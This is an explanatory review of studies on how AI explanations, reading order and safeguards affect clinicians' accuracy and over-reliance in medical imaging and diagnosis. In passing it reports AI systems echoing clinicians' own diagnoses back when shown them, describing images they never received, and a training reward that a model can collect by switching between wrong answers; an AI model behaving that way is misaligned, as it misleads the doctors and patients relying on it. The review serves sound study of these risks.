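Early experiments mostly used images as explanations. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) studied 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Without AI, the participants were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw predictions from a standard model and from one the researchers had made systematically biased. Half also saw image-based explanations.

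| Model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations appeared to recover about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with effects from 2.7 points of extra harm to 7.2 points of benefit, so explanations of this kind may still help somewhat. They clearly did not remove the harm, although regulators had recently called for explanations to protect against model errors.

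The kind of picture used to explain AI advice also affects physicians' accuracy. In an experiment published in 2024, 220 American physicians each read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was wrong for two of the X-rays. Some physicians saw a box around the suspicious part of the X-ray, while others saw a typical example of the suggested disease for comparison. When the advice was right, physicians' accuracy was 92.8% with boxes and 85.3% with examples. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with examples, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

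The boxes also led physicians to agree with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. Physicians did not rate the advice with boxes as more useful or feel more confident in their diagnoses, so they may not have noticed the effect. Because every physician saw some kind of explanation, the experiment can't show whether either kind was better than none.

Other tests of visual explanations found that they improved accuracy little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI prediction and to 88.5% when a saliency map was added, but the second increase was not significant. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), explanations based on features that dermatologists look for increased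 trust and confidence but did not improve diagnosis.

In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour said developers still needed better tools for explaining a model's decisions to clinicians in terms they could understand. Written explanations are an obvious candidate.

### Text compared with saliency maps

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) compared text explanations with saliency maps. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had some training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant read 80 X-rays. For each X-ray, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant decided whether it was absent, possibly present or definitely present.

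The suggestions came with no explanation for 20 films, a saliency map for 20, a written explanation for 20, and both for the remaining 20. Participants thought they were using four different AI systems, but the same classifier produced all the suggestions. The researchers chose the films so that 70% of the suggestions were right.

Three radiologists had also scored each explanation for factual accuracy, but not for faithfulness. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations into a more accurate half and a less accurate half, giving four pairings of explanation and advice.

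| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate explanation | Convincing | Misleading |
| Less accurate explanation | Confusing | Revealing |

A revealing explanation has errors that expose wrong advice, while a confusing one makes the doctor doubt correct advice. The misleading pairing, an accurate explanation with wrong advice, is perhaps the hardest to imagine because an accurate explanation seems harmless. For example, suppose heart failure has caused the opacity at the base of the man's right lung, and the model suggests pneumonia and points out the opacity. The doctor checks the film, finds the opacity and becomes more confident in the wrong diagnosis. Checking that a stated finding is present therefore doesn't protect a doctor who doesn't ask what else could have caused it.

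When the advice was wrong, participants with text alone were 6.2 points less accurate than those with maps alone and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Misleading text explanations made participants 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than no explanation did. When correct advice came with a poor explanation, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with maps, because they tended to agree with the AI anyway.

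These effects cancelled out, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. A loss of 7.3 points on the 30% of films with wrong advice lowers average accuracy by about 2.2 points, and a gain of only 3.1 points on the other 70% would offset that. Measuring only overall accuracy would not have revealed the over-reliance.

Saving time does not seem to explain why participants accepted the text, since they spent an average of 43 seconds on a film with text and 36 seconds on one without an explanation. They also preferred text to maps, and estimated that the system with maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text.

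Adding a map may have helped because participants could see when it highlighted the wrong area. When they correctly rejected a suggestion, they rated less accurate maps as more useful, but they did not rate text this way. Combining text and maps gave the best results when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice, although the paper reports a gain over no explanation of 4.3 points in one passage and 6.3 in another.

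Some of the effects Kayser and colleagues found were no longer significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons, so the evidence that text alone causes over-reliance is weaker than the abstract suggests. The benefit of the combination in matching cases remained significant.

The experiment also used a small model that had learned to write explanations by training on sentences from radiology reports. Its explanations were usually worse when its advice was wrong, which gave participants a clue. A newer model may write equally good explanations for wrong answers, which would remove that clue.

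### Step-by-step reasoning and ranked lists

A larger experiment found a benefit from written explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose the same 20 cases, for a total of 2,020 assessments. The cases came from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and each included a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. The radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

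The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The standard output gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation. The ranked list gave five diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the chain-of-thought output explained step by step how the model had supposedly reached a single diagnosis. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's errors.

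| | Standard output | Ranked list | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases GPT-4 got right, out of 20 | 15 | 13 with its first choice, 16 anywhere in the list | 16 |
| Radiologists' gain over working alone | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Radiologists who agreed with a right diagnosis | 81% to 90% | 75% to 88% | 91% to 94% |
| Radiologists who agreed with a wrong diagnosis | 25% to 31% | 63% to 80% | 30% |

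The ranges depend on whether the explanation was also correct. Agreement with the ranked list means agreement with its first choice. Only chain of thought produced a statistically significant gain, and it was also significantly better than the standard output and the ranked list.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify GPT-4's errors. The comparison with the ranked list supports this, but radiologists agreed with wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw the reasoning as when they saw the standard output. They also agreed with right diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning contained errors (94%) than when it was correct (91%), which is hard to reconcile with careful checking.

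Part of the gain may have come from GPT-4's answers, which differed across the three prompts. Each case counts for 5 points of a radiologist's score. The chain-of-thought output was right on one more case than the standard output, which could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points between those two groups. The chain-of-thought output was also right on three more cases than the first choices in the ranked list. That could account for the whole 9.7-point gap between those groups, although the ranked list often included the right diagnosis lower down.

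The team tried to correct for this in two ways. Chain of thought kept its advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right. But it no longer had a significant effect when the team looked only at cases in which the diagnoses and explanations were either right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with chain of thought, 95.8% with the ranked list and 89.6% with the standard output, compared with 77.6% when working alone.

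The matched cases give the fairest comparison of the formats, but the comparison is inconclusive. Restricting the analysis to these cases left fewer than 20 and, as Spitzer and colleagues point out, removed those on which the formats differed most. The high scores also suggest that GPT-4 was right in nearly all the remaining cases, so these cases reveal little about how radiologists respond to its errors.

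It is surprising that radiologists agreed so often with wrong first choices in the ranked list, because doctors use differential diagnoses to avoid settling on an answer too early. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases, and in three of them the right diagnosis was second. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stop looking for other possibilities. That could explain why they overlooked diagnoses missing from the list, but not why they preferred the first choice to the second.

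Some radiologists would probably have given the same wrong diagnoses without help, as doctors did in the simulated consultations described earlier. The agreement rates include these coincidences, and the three formats were wrong on different sets of cases, so the ranked list may look more misleading than it was.

The study used only 20 cases, so a few unusual ones could change the ranking of the formats, however many radiologists took part. GPT-4's outputs were also partly random, so another run could have given different answers. The GPT-4 version was from February 2024, but the radiologists took part in late 2025.

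### Good arguments for wrong diagnoses

Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital examined whether better arguments for wrong diagnoses lead radiologists to accept more of them. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports the results, which appeared in *Radiology* in August 2026. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases from X-rays, CT, MRI or PET scans. They first read the cases alone, then chose from several diagnoses after seeing a model's suggestion and its reasons, according to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*.

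In one case, a 50-year-old woman with a lump on the front of her chest had a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining around the lung, but the model suggested synovial sarcoma, a cancer. Its explanation described the lump's location and appearance on the scan, and scored 4 out of 5 for quality. Four of the five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis. In another case, the model correctly identified mucormycosis, a serious fungal infection, and explained it well. Three of the five readers had been wrong at first, but all five chose the right answer after seeing the model's advice.

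Better explanations had both effects across the whole study. They lowered the odds that readers would reject a right suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) and raised the odds that they would accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). If readers would otherwise accept 30% of wrong suggestions, an odds ratio of 1.71 raises that share to about 42%:

0.30/0.70 × 1.71 ≈ 0.73, and 0.73/1.73 ≈ 42%

It is less clear that the quality of the explanation caused the change, because the researchers did not compare a good and a bad argument for the same wrong diagnosis. Some wrong diagnoses fit the images better than others, so they are easier to defend and more tempting to a reader. Some readers may have thought synovial sarcoma was likely even without the model's reasons.

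The two kinds of AI assistance also differed in both model and input. GPT-5 received a radiologist's written description of the images and was right in 76% of cases, while GPT-4o received the images themselves and was right in 27%. AuntMinnie's summary attributes the improvement to the written descriptions, but the model changed as well, so the study can't show how much each contributed.

The description gave GPT-5 an expert's account of what was visible, so the model's explanations could contain accurate findings even when its diagnosis was wrong. Kayser and colleagues call this combination misleading. A doctor who uploads only an image gives the model no such description.

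### How far expertise protects readers

In the Seoul study, readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54). If this effect simply multiplies with that of a better explanation, these readers would still accept about 28% of wrong suggestions, compared with 42% in the example above. Expertise would then roughly cancel the effect of the better explanation.

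Readers who were more confident in their own answers also accepted fewer wrong suggestions, though this effect was smaller (odds ratio 0.80). The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* describes similar findings for expertise and self-confidence in earlier studies, most of which did not involve language models.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises experiments by Xu and colleagues in which members of the public and primary care doctors diagnosed skin conditions with AI help. Explanations written by a language model increased automation bias among the lay participants, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. A patient who asks a chatbot about a photograph of a mole lacks a doctor's training and usually has no doctor present.

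Less experienced doctors may also benefit more from explanations. In *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, Morton describes a later experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which correct advice came with annotations on the chest X-rays. The annotations significantly improved the accuracy of internal medicine and emergency doctors. Radiologists became more confident but not significantly more accurate.

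Experts can reject good advice too. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images before and after seeing a classifier's recommendation. When the recommendation contradicted their first diagnosis, professors accepted it 66% of the time, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents.

| | Conflicting recommendations rejected | Final diagnosis right after rejecting |
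|---|---|---|
| Professors | 26 of 76 | 11 of 26 |
| Senior residents | 30 of 187 | 14 of 30 |
| Junior residents | 48 of 236 | 8 of 48 |

Professors rejected the classifier's recommendation more often than senior residents did, but their rejections were no more likely to be right. The classifier was accurate enough that most rejections were mistakes, and clinicians who accepted a conflicting recommendation were right 96% of the time. The professors' greater resistance was therefore not an advantage in itself. Junior residents' rejections were right in only one case out of six, which suggests that some experience helps a doctor decide when to disagree.

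A doctor's expertise can also affect the quality of the AI's advice. In an experiment reported by AuntMinnie, neuroradiologists, radiology residents, and neurology or neurosurgery residents described 40 brain scans in writing, and GPT-4.1 suggested diagnoses from their descriptions. The model's accuracy closely followed the quality of the descriptions. An inexperienced doctor using such a system may therefore receive worse suggestions and be less able to reject them.

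### Why the experiments disagree

The Oxford-led and Munich-led experiments tested different readers, explanations and outcomes, so their results may not conflict, even though written explanations led to over-reliance in one and improved accuracy in the other.

| Study | Readers | Comparison | How often the AI was right | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | Image-based explanations or none | Varied between a standard and a biased model | Explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased model |
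| Kayser and colleagues | 85 students and doctors, not specialist radiologists | Text, map, both or neither | 70% | Text led to more agreement with wrong advice than maps did |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists | Standard output, ranked list, chain of thought or no AI | 65% to 80% | Chain of thought gave the highest accuracy |
| Song and colleagues | 10 readers with different levels of expertise | Better or worse explanations | 27% or 76% | Better explanations increased acceptance of right and wrong suggestions |

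The studies seem to conflict largely because each team emphasised a different outcome. Spitzer and colleagues focused on average accuracy. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of their groups of radiologists, so radiologists could improve their scores by agreeing with it more often. Kayser and colleagues looked separately at wrong advice, where any increase in agreement is harmful. An explanation that makes clinicians trust the AI more could produce both results.

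The experiments also used different comparisons. GPT-4's standard output was more than a bare label like "pneumonia". It averaged 63 words and sometimes included a brief reason, so comparing it with chain of thought shows the effect of a longer explanation more than the effect of having one at all. Kayser and colleagues included bare labels, but their explanations came from a much weaker language model.

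Differences in expertise probably contributed too, since specialists may be better at using detailed reasoning. However, neither experiment gave the same explanations to both specialists and students, so this is a guess.

Clinicians' reliance on AI advice is clearer when measured against what each clinician would have decided alone. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 physicians who used CORA, an assistant that cites sources for its answers. When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician adopted its answer 64.3% of the time. Physicians who were right when CORA was wrong kept the correct answer 64.6% of the time and gave it up in the other third or so of cases. An improvement in average accuracy could easily hide those losses.

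The citations may have helped physicians recognise good advice. When a correct answer from CORA could have fixed a physician's mistake, physicians adopted it 77% of the time if at least one citation supported it and 34% of the time if none did. CORA was also more often correct when a citation supported its answer, so a supporting citation was some evidence that the answer was right. But the researchers did not add or remove citations at random, so the answers with supporting citations may have been more convincing for other reasons.

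In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised agreement with correct AI advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, with no measurable fall in how often people overrode wrong advice. But the effect of explanations on agreement did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, which is consistent with explanations making people agree more with both. The experiment may not have been precise enough to detect an increase in agreement with wrong advice.

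Clinicians' own reports are even weaker evidence. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, radiologists gave the model's full reasoning high ratings on a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether the AI had biased them towards incorrect conclusions. One radiologist reconsidered a diagnosis after the model connected an enlarged heart with a diffuse opacity and suggested heart failure. But a radiologist who has accepted a wrong suggestion usually doesn't know it and so can't report the bias.

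### Separating fluency from content

None of these experiments with clinicians isolates the effect of fluent writing. A chain-of-thought explanation contains more medical facts than a label, and a highly rated explanation usually contains better ones. If doctors then agree with the AI more often, they may be responding to the facts, the style or both.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied the style of explanations while keeping the AI's prediction the same. They asked 320 people recruited online to predict either whether a person's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o wrote a neutral, a mildly persuasive and an extremely persuasive explanation for each of its predictions. Each participant saw the predictions either with one style of explanation or alone. The explanations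 were similar in length and reading difficulty.

The style had no significant effect on participants' accuracy. But explanations made participants follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive explanations also made participants slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but this result still needs a planned test.

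Even this comparison did not fully isolate the effect of persuasiveness. The extremely persuasive explanations contained exaggerated and manipulative language, and GPT-4o wrote each version separately, so the arguments could differ along with the style. Participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right. Doctors rarely get such quick feedback, so they may take longer to notice that a persuasive system is unreliable.

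In *But it sounded confident*, lay participants read accurate and inaccurate medical advice from a chatbot, worded either confidently or tentatively. This small change in tone had little effect, and participants generally thought the chatbot was confident in both versions. Tentative phrases may therefore fail to warn patients, because patients don't recognize them as signs of uncertainty.

*What's the Difference?* (2026) compared human-like and machine-like voices for an AI that helped people diagnose themselves. The voice made no measurable difference. People's decisions depended on the diagnosis the AI recommended, whether or not it was accurate.

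To measure how fluency affects doctors, researchers could show them the same X-ray with the same AI diagnosis and supporting facts, written in two styles. For the 70-year-old man, one version might read "Opacity, right base. Fever. Pneumonia." The other would put the same facts into a polished paragraph. Some of the AI diagnoses would have to be wrong, and the doctors would have to record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. If more doctors abandoned a correct diagnosis after reading the paragraph than after reading the terse version, the difference would be due to the style.

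## Tests, reading procedures and rules that reduce the risk

Doctors often miss wrong advice, so a hospital also needs safeguards that don't depend on them noticing it. Some apply before the hospital buys a model, and others apply while a doctor is using it.

### Testing on local patients

A model that learned shortcuts at one hospital may fail at another, so hospitals that buy a model should test it on their own patients. The pneumonia classifier that Zech and colleagues tried in Indiana gave so many false alarms that it would have failed such a test quickly.

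Measuring how often a model misses disease takes much longer. If a model detects 90 of 100 diseased patients, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%. The hospital needs about 10,000 films to find those 100 patients if 1% of patients have the disease. Suppose 20 of the 100 belong to the group that matters most, such as people with an untreated collapsed lung, and the model detects 18. The plausible range for that group is 70% to 97%, which is too wide to be reassuring. Small hospitals would have to pool their cases.

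Test results also go out of date. An editorial described by Diagnostic Imaging (2026) recommends routine local audits, especially after software updates, to catch a fall in accuracy before it affects radiologists' vigilance. A hospital that uses a commercial language model over the internet may not control when the model changes.

A hospital has to test the model both alone and together with a radiologist. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies point out that recent studies question the common assumption that a radiologist and an AI tool will catch each other's errors.

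### Removing questions that don't need the image

Published benchmark scores are a poor substitute for local tests, partly because models can answer many of the questions without the image. Asadi and colleagues propose a method called B-Clean to filter out such questions. They give every model being compared the questions without the images, and without mentioning that the images are missing. They remove any question that at least one model answers correctly, then compare the models on the remaining questions with the images included.

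About three-quarters of the questions disappeared from each of three benchmarks.

| | MicroVQA (microscopy) | MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | MMMU-Pro (general) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions before | 1,042 | 2,000 | 1,730 |
| Questions after | 240 | 514 | 428 |
| GPT-5.1, before and after | 61.5%, 15.4% | 65.5%, 41.1% | 76.0%, 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, before and after | 63.5%, 22.1% | 65.9%, 39.1% | 68.0%, 68.2% |
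| Gemini 3 Pro, before and after | 68.8%, 23.2% | 77.8%, 52.3% | 81.0%, 72.8% |

B-Clean also removes questions that a model got right by luck, so the lower scores do not directly measure how well the models interpret images. For 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), at least one of three models guessing at random among five options would pick the right answer, and many of those questions do need the image.

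The method also keeps the questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer. That probably explains why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining microscopy questions, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. A model that gives the image some weight, but not enough to overcome misleading text, would do badly on these questions.

Asadi and colleagues therefore treat the cleaned scores as a comparison among the models used in the cleaning. Even that comparison is rough. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped ranks on two benchmarks, but after cleaning they were about ten questions apart on one and five on the other.

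Reporting each model's score with and without images, as the team also recommends, avoids the selection problem. This text-only control takes little effort, and a buyer can ask for it. It can't show whether the answer changes with the disease, so that needs a separate image swap test.

### Training a model to depend on the image

Developers can also try changing how they train the model. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a correct answer regardless of how the model reached it. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* describes a model called CORAL, trained with an extra reward for changing its answer when the image changes.

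For each training question, the researchers searched for the most similar image with a different correct answer. They built 5,778 such pairs. The reward is

reward = 1 if the answer is correct + 0.5 if the answer differs on the look-alike image

Suppose the film shows pneumonia and its look-alike doesn't. A model that answers "pneumonia" to both scores 1, and a model that answers "pneumonia" only to the first scores 1.5. Ignoring the image therefore lowers the score even when the answer is right. But the second answer doesn't have to be correct to add the half point, so a model can also get it by switching from one wrong answer to another.

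The researchers compared CORAL with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the open model they had started from, on 400 questions from four medical benchmarks.

| | Original model | CORAL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the right image | 56.5% | 63.3% |
| Accuracy with no image | 34.5% | 50.8% |
| Same answer after the image is cut up and shuffled | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Wrong with the right image but correct with the shuffled one | 14.0% | 6.0% |

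Accuracy rose by 6.7 points, though the data are compatible with a rise of about 1 to 12.5 points. The last row, which covers what the researchers count as a form of visual hallucination, also shows a clear improvement.

The other two rows are less encouraging. Accuracy rose more without the image than with it, so the gain from having the image fell from 22 points to 12.5. This may be because the original model more often declined to answer without an image, which is the right behaviour but scores as an error. That doesn't explain why CORAL kept its answer more often than the original model did when the images were shuffled. The researchers report this as an unfavourable result and call the method "useful but incomplete".

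Three of the four test benchmarks also supplied training images. On the fourth, VQA-RAD, accuracy rose by 6 points, which could be chance. Another version of the same model may matter more to buyers. It was trained on medical images but rewarded only for correct answers, and it scored 58.8% with the images and 54.8% without them, so training on images does not by itself make a model use them.

### Checking that the image arrived

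When an upload fails or hospital software drops the picture, a model may describe an image it never received. The simplest protection is to have ordinary software, not the model itself, confirm that a readable image of the right type reached the model and block the question if it didn't.

Asadi and colleagues also suggest sending each question twice, with and without the image, and comparing the answers. If the answers regularly match, the image probably has no effect. In a companion study of heart-imaging models, the team combined these comparisons with checks between different types of data. They report that descriptions of missing images fell to zero with no loss of diagnostic accuracy.

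The comparison is harder to interpret for a single patient, because a model that outputs "normal" without an image will often output "normal" with one and be correct both times. Neither check detects when the model has received another patient's image.

### Handing uncertain cases to a person

A hospital can set a confidence threshold and pass every case below it to a doctor. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 films. Its confidence is above the threshold for 600 films, and it gets 95% of those right. It gets only 60% of the other 400 right. If the hospital used the model on all 1,000 films, the model would make 190 errors. If doctors read the 400 low-confidence films instead, the model would make 30 errors on the remaining 600.

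All of that benefit depends on the model being right more often when its stated confidence is higher. If it were right on 81% of films at every confidence level, the 600 it kept would contain 114 errors, the same rate as before, and doctors would have 400 more films to read without any improvement in that rate.

RadLE 2.0 showed that current models don't do this reliably. Wienholt and colleagues found that word probabilities worked better than written percentages, but a hospital needs access to those probabilities and enough labelled films of its own to choose the threshold. It also has to weigh the harm of a wrong answer against the cost of a doctor's time, and it can't get that judgement from a benchmark.

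Another choice is what the doctor sees when the AI hands over a case. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's reading and their own as independent evidence, although both were based partly on the same image.

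The second mistake, treating the AI's reading as independent of the radiologist's, can be large. Suppose each favours pneumonia by 4 to 1. If the readings were independent, the combined odds would be 16 to 1, or 94%. If the same ambiguous shadow produced both, the odds are still 4 to 1, or 80%.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is best to give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person assisted by the AI. A threshold that passes uncertain cases to a doctor fits this advice well, provided the doctor doesn't see the model's guess. But the hospital must then trust the AI to handle its share alone, and the evidence doesn't support that for general language models.

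### Recording the doctor's own reading first

When doctors use AI advice, the usual proposal is that they write down their own reading before seeing the advice, so they can compare the two. Pesapane, who led a mammography experiment on doctors' use of AI advice, suggests this, along with training on the ways AI commonly fails.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the idea with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each looked for 33 possible findings on 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results at once, and the other eight had to record a provisional reading first. The table gives agreement with the AI for non-critical findings, and accuracy for findings on which experts seldom disagree.

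| | AI shown at once | Own reading first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-critical findings reported when the AI flagged them | 76% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Reading first helped the radiologists reject some wrong advice from the AI, but it also led them to reject some good advice. If the figures are taken at face value, reading first gains 4 points when the AI is wrong and loses 2 when it is right, so it improves results overall only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. This AI was wrong on about 6% of findings. The study was small, and the differences are no larger than its uncertainty, but the trade-off is real and any hospital adopting the rule should expect it.

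Radiologists who read the images before seeing the AI's result revised only 70 of 10,560 judgements, including about 5% of those in which they had disagreed with the AI. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion than radiologists who saw its result first. For findings that needed immediate care, the order made almost no difference, perhaps because all the radiologists looked more carefully.

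In a study of mammograms, asking radiologists to rate each examination before seeing the AI's rating gave much less protection. Six breast radiologists read 200 examinations, and the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the readers followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 decisions (36.1%) when they saw it first. When they saw it after rating the examination themselves, they gave up a correct rating for the wrong one in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

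Heatmaps cut both rates roughly in half, a much better result than in most earlier experiments with saliency maps. But each reader did the heatmap phase last, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

A third experiment, in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), had contrary results. Five specialists diagnosed cases before consulting a language-model agent, and six other doctors used it throughout. The first group ended up agreeing with the agent more than the second did, and the second group was no less accurate. The groups were small and made up of different doctors, so the workflow may not have caused these results.

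*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, reports the largest trial, which used written cases. It assigned 70 clinicians to see the diagnoses of a customised GPT-4 either before or after giving their own. Those who saw the AI first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%, up from 75% before they saw it. The 3-point difference was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, however, those who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone did at least as well as the clinicians, so the trial favoured clinicians who agreed with it and barely tested whether they could resist bad advice. Even so, in 8% of cases clinicians made worse decisions on diagnosis and next steps after consulting it.

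Everett and colleagues also found that the AI often repeated clinicians' diagnoses when it could see them. It was supposed to analyse each case independently, but when clinicians went first, it received their answers along with the case. In a sample of 29 such cases, all three of the clinician's diagnoses reappeared in the AI's own list 48% of the time. When the AI went first, the figure was 3%. A doctor who types "I think this is pneumonia" and then asks for a second opinion may just get their own opinion back, so the software should store the doctor's reading where the model can't see it.

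Having clinicians read a case before they see the AI's output seems to add only a modest amount of time. The dog X-rays took a little over three minutes each in both groups. In Everett's trial, clinicians who went first took 57 seconds longer per case, or 92 seconds longer after the researchers excluded six people who hadn't followed the procedure. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of studies on detecting lung nodules in CT scans, estimates that showing the AI's marks afterwards adds about 78 seconds per case and showing them from the start saves 11 seconds, but neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero. In a pilot study, *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), showing the marks from the start lengthened chest X-ray readings because readers found the lesion sooner but then examined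 it for longer.

Doctors can also be too ready to reject the AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, either an AI or a person gave the first of two opinions on each mammogram. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. But second readers also dismissed a few cancers the AI had correctly flagged. Final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a person did (85.0%), mainly because the AI flagged too many healthy women.

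On this evidence, a hospital can't count on reading order to prevent over-reliance. Recording the first reading may be more useful for measuring the problem. With both readings on file, the hospital can count how often its doctors gave up a correct diagnosis after seeing the AI's answer, and how often they ignored a correction.

### What the Swedish trial tested

The Swedish screening trial mentioned earlier tested a whole procedure, from image to outcome. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Two radiologists read each mammogram in the group screened without AI. In the AI group, the program's assessment determined whether one or two radiologists would read the mammogram, and the program marked suspicious areas.

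The main outcome was interval cancers, those diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Cancers that every reader missed eventually show up in this count, whereas comparing the readers with each other can't reveal them.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

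The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, and the data are compatible with ratios from 0.65 to 1.18. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept the AI procedure if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. They narrowly ruled it out, but could not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, and false alarms did not increase. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) also reports earlier results from the same trial, in which AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% and raised the number of cancers detected by 29%. Public bodies and a cancer charity funded the study.

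This is strong evidence against dismissing a system just because it matches patterns. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the program as Transpara 1.7.0, which is also a statistical system. It helped because the researchers knew its intended use and tested it in that use.

This evidence does not carry over to chatbots. Transpara does one job on one kind of image. Users don't type questions into it, so their wording can't influence its answer, and it doesn't write a paragraph defending its result. The trial specified a single version of the software, and a radiologist read every mammogram. Almost none of these conditions hold when a general model reads a photograph of an X-ray for a worried patient. Justifying the same confidence in a general model would require a separate trial, with a fixed version, a defined group of patients and follow-up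 long enough to find the diseases it missed.

The result is also specific to the procedure tested. The trial doesn't separate the effect of the marks from that of the triage, and the baseline would be different in a country where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram.

### Reports drafted by AI

Developers now want AI to write radiology reports, a broader task than flagging a cancer. Aidoc, which sells imaging software to hospitals, released results for its drafting tool First Read on November 30, 2026. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes a preliminary study of more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays. Specialists rated the finished reports without knowing which radiologists had used the tool. They found discrepancies likely to matter clinically in 2.4% of CT reports written with it and 4.4% of those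 written without it. For chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3% and 4.8%.

That is one fewer such discrepancy in every 50 CT reports, a worthwhile gain if it holds up. The study's blinding and size support the result. But Aidoc released the results about its own product, and the reports were checked against another radiologist's opinion instead of a biopsy or the patient's later course. A reviewer can miss a finding that is also missing from the draft. The overall rates also combine good and bad drafts, so they can't show how often radiologists signed an incorrect one.

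Time savings are easier to demonstrate. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists who could copy and edit a language model's draft estimated that they took about 13 minutes to read a CT scan and write the report, compared with 26 without the draft. They also said they had missed nothing in their initial review, so they thought the model had mostly saved them writing time. Fahrner and Rajpurkar (2025) likewise tested their own system, which drafts reports on abdominal CT scans, with seven radiologists who each read 50 cases.

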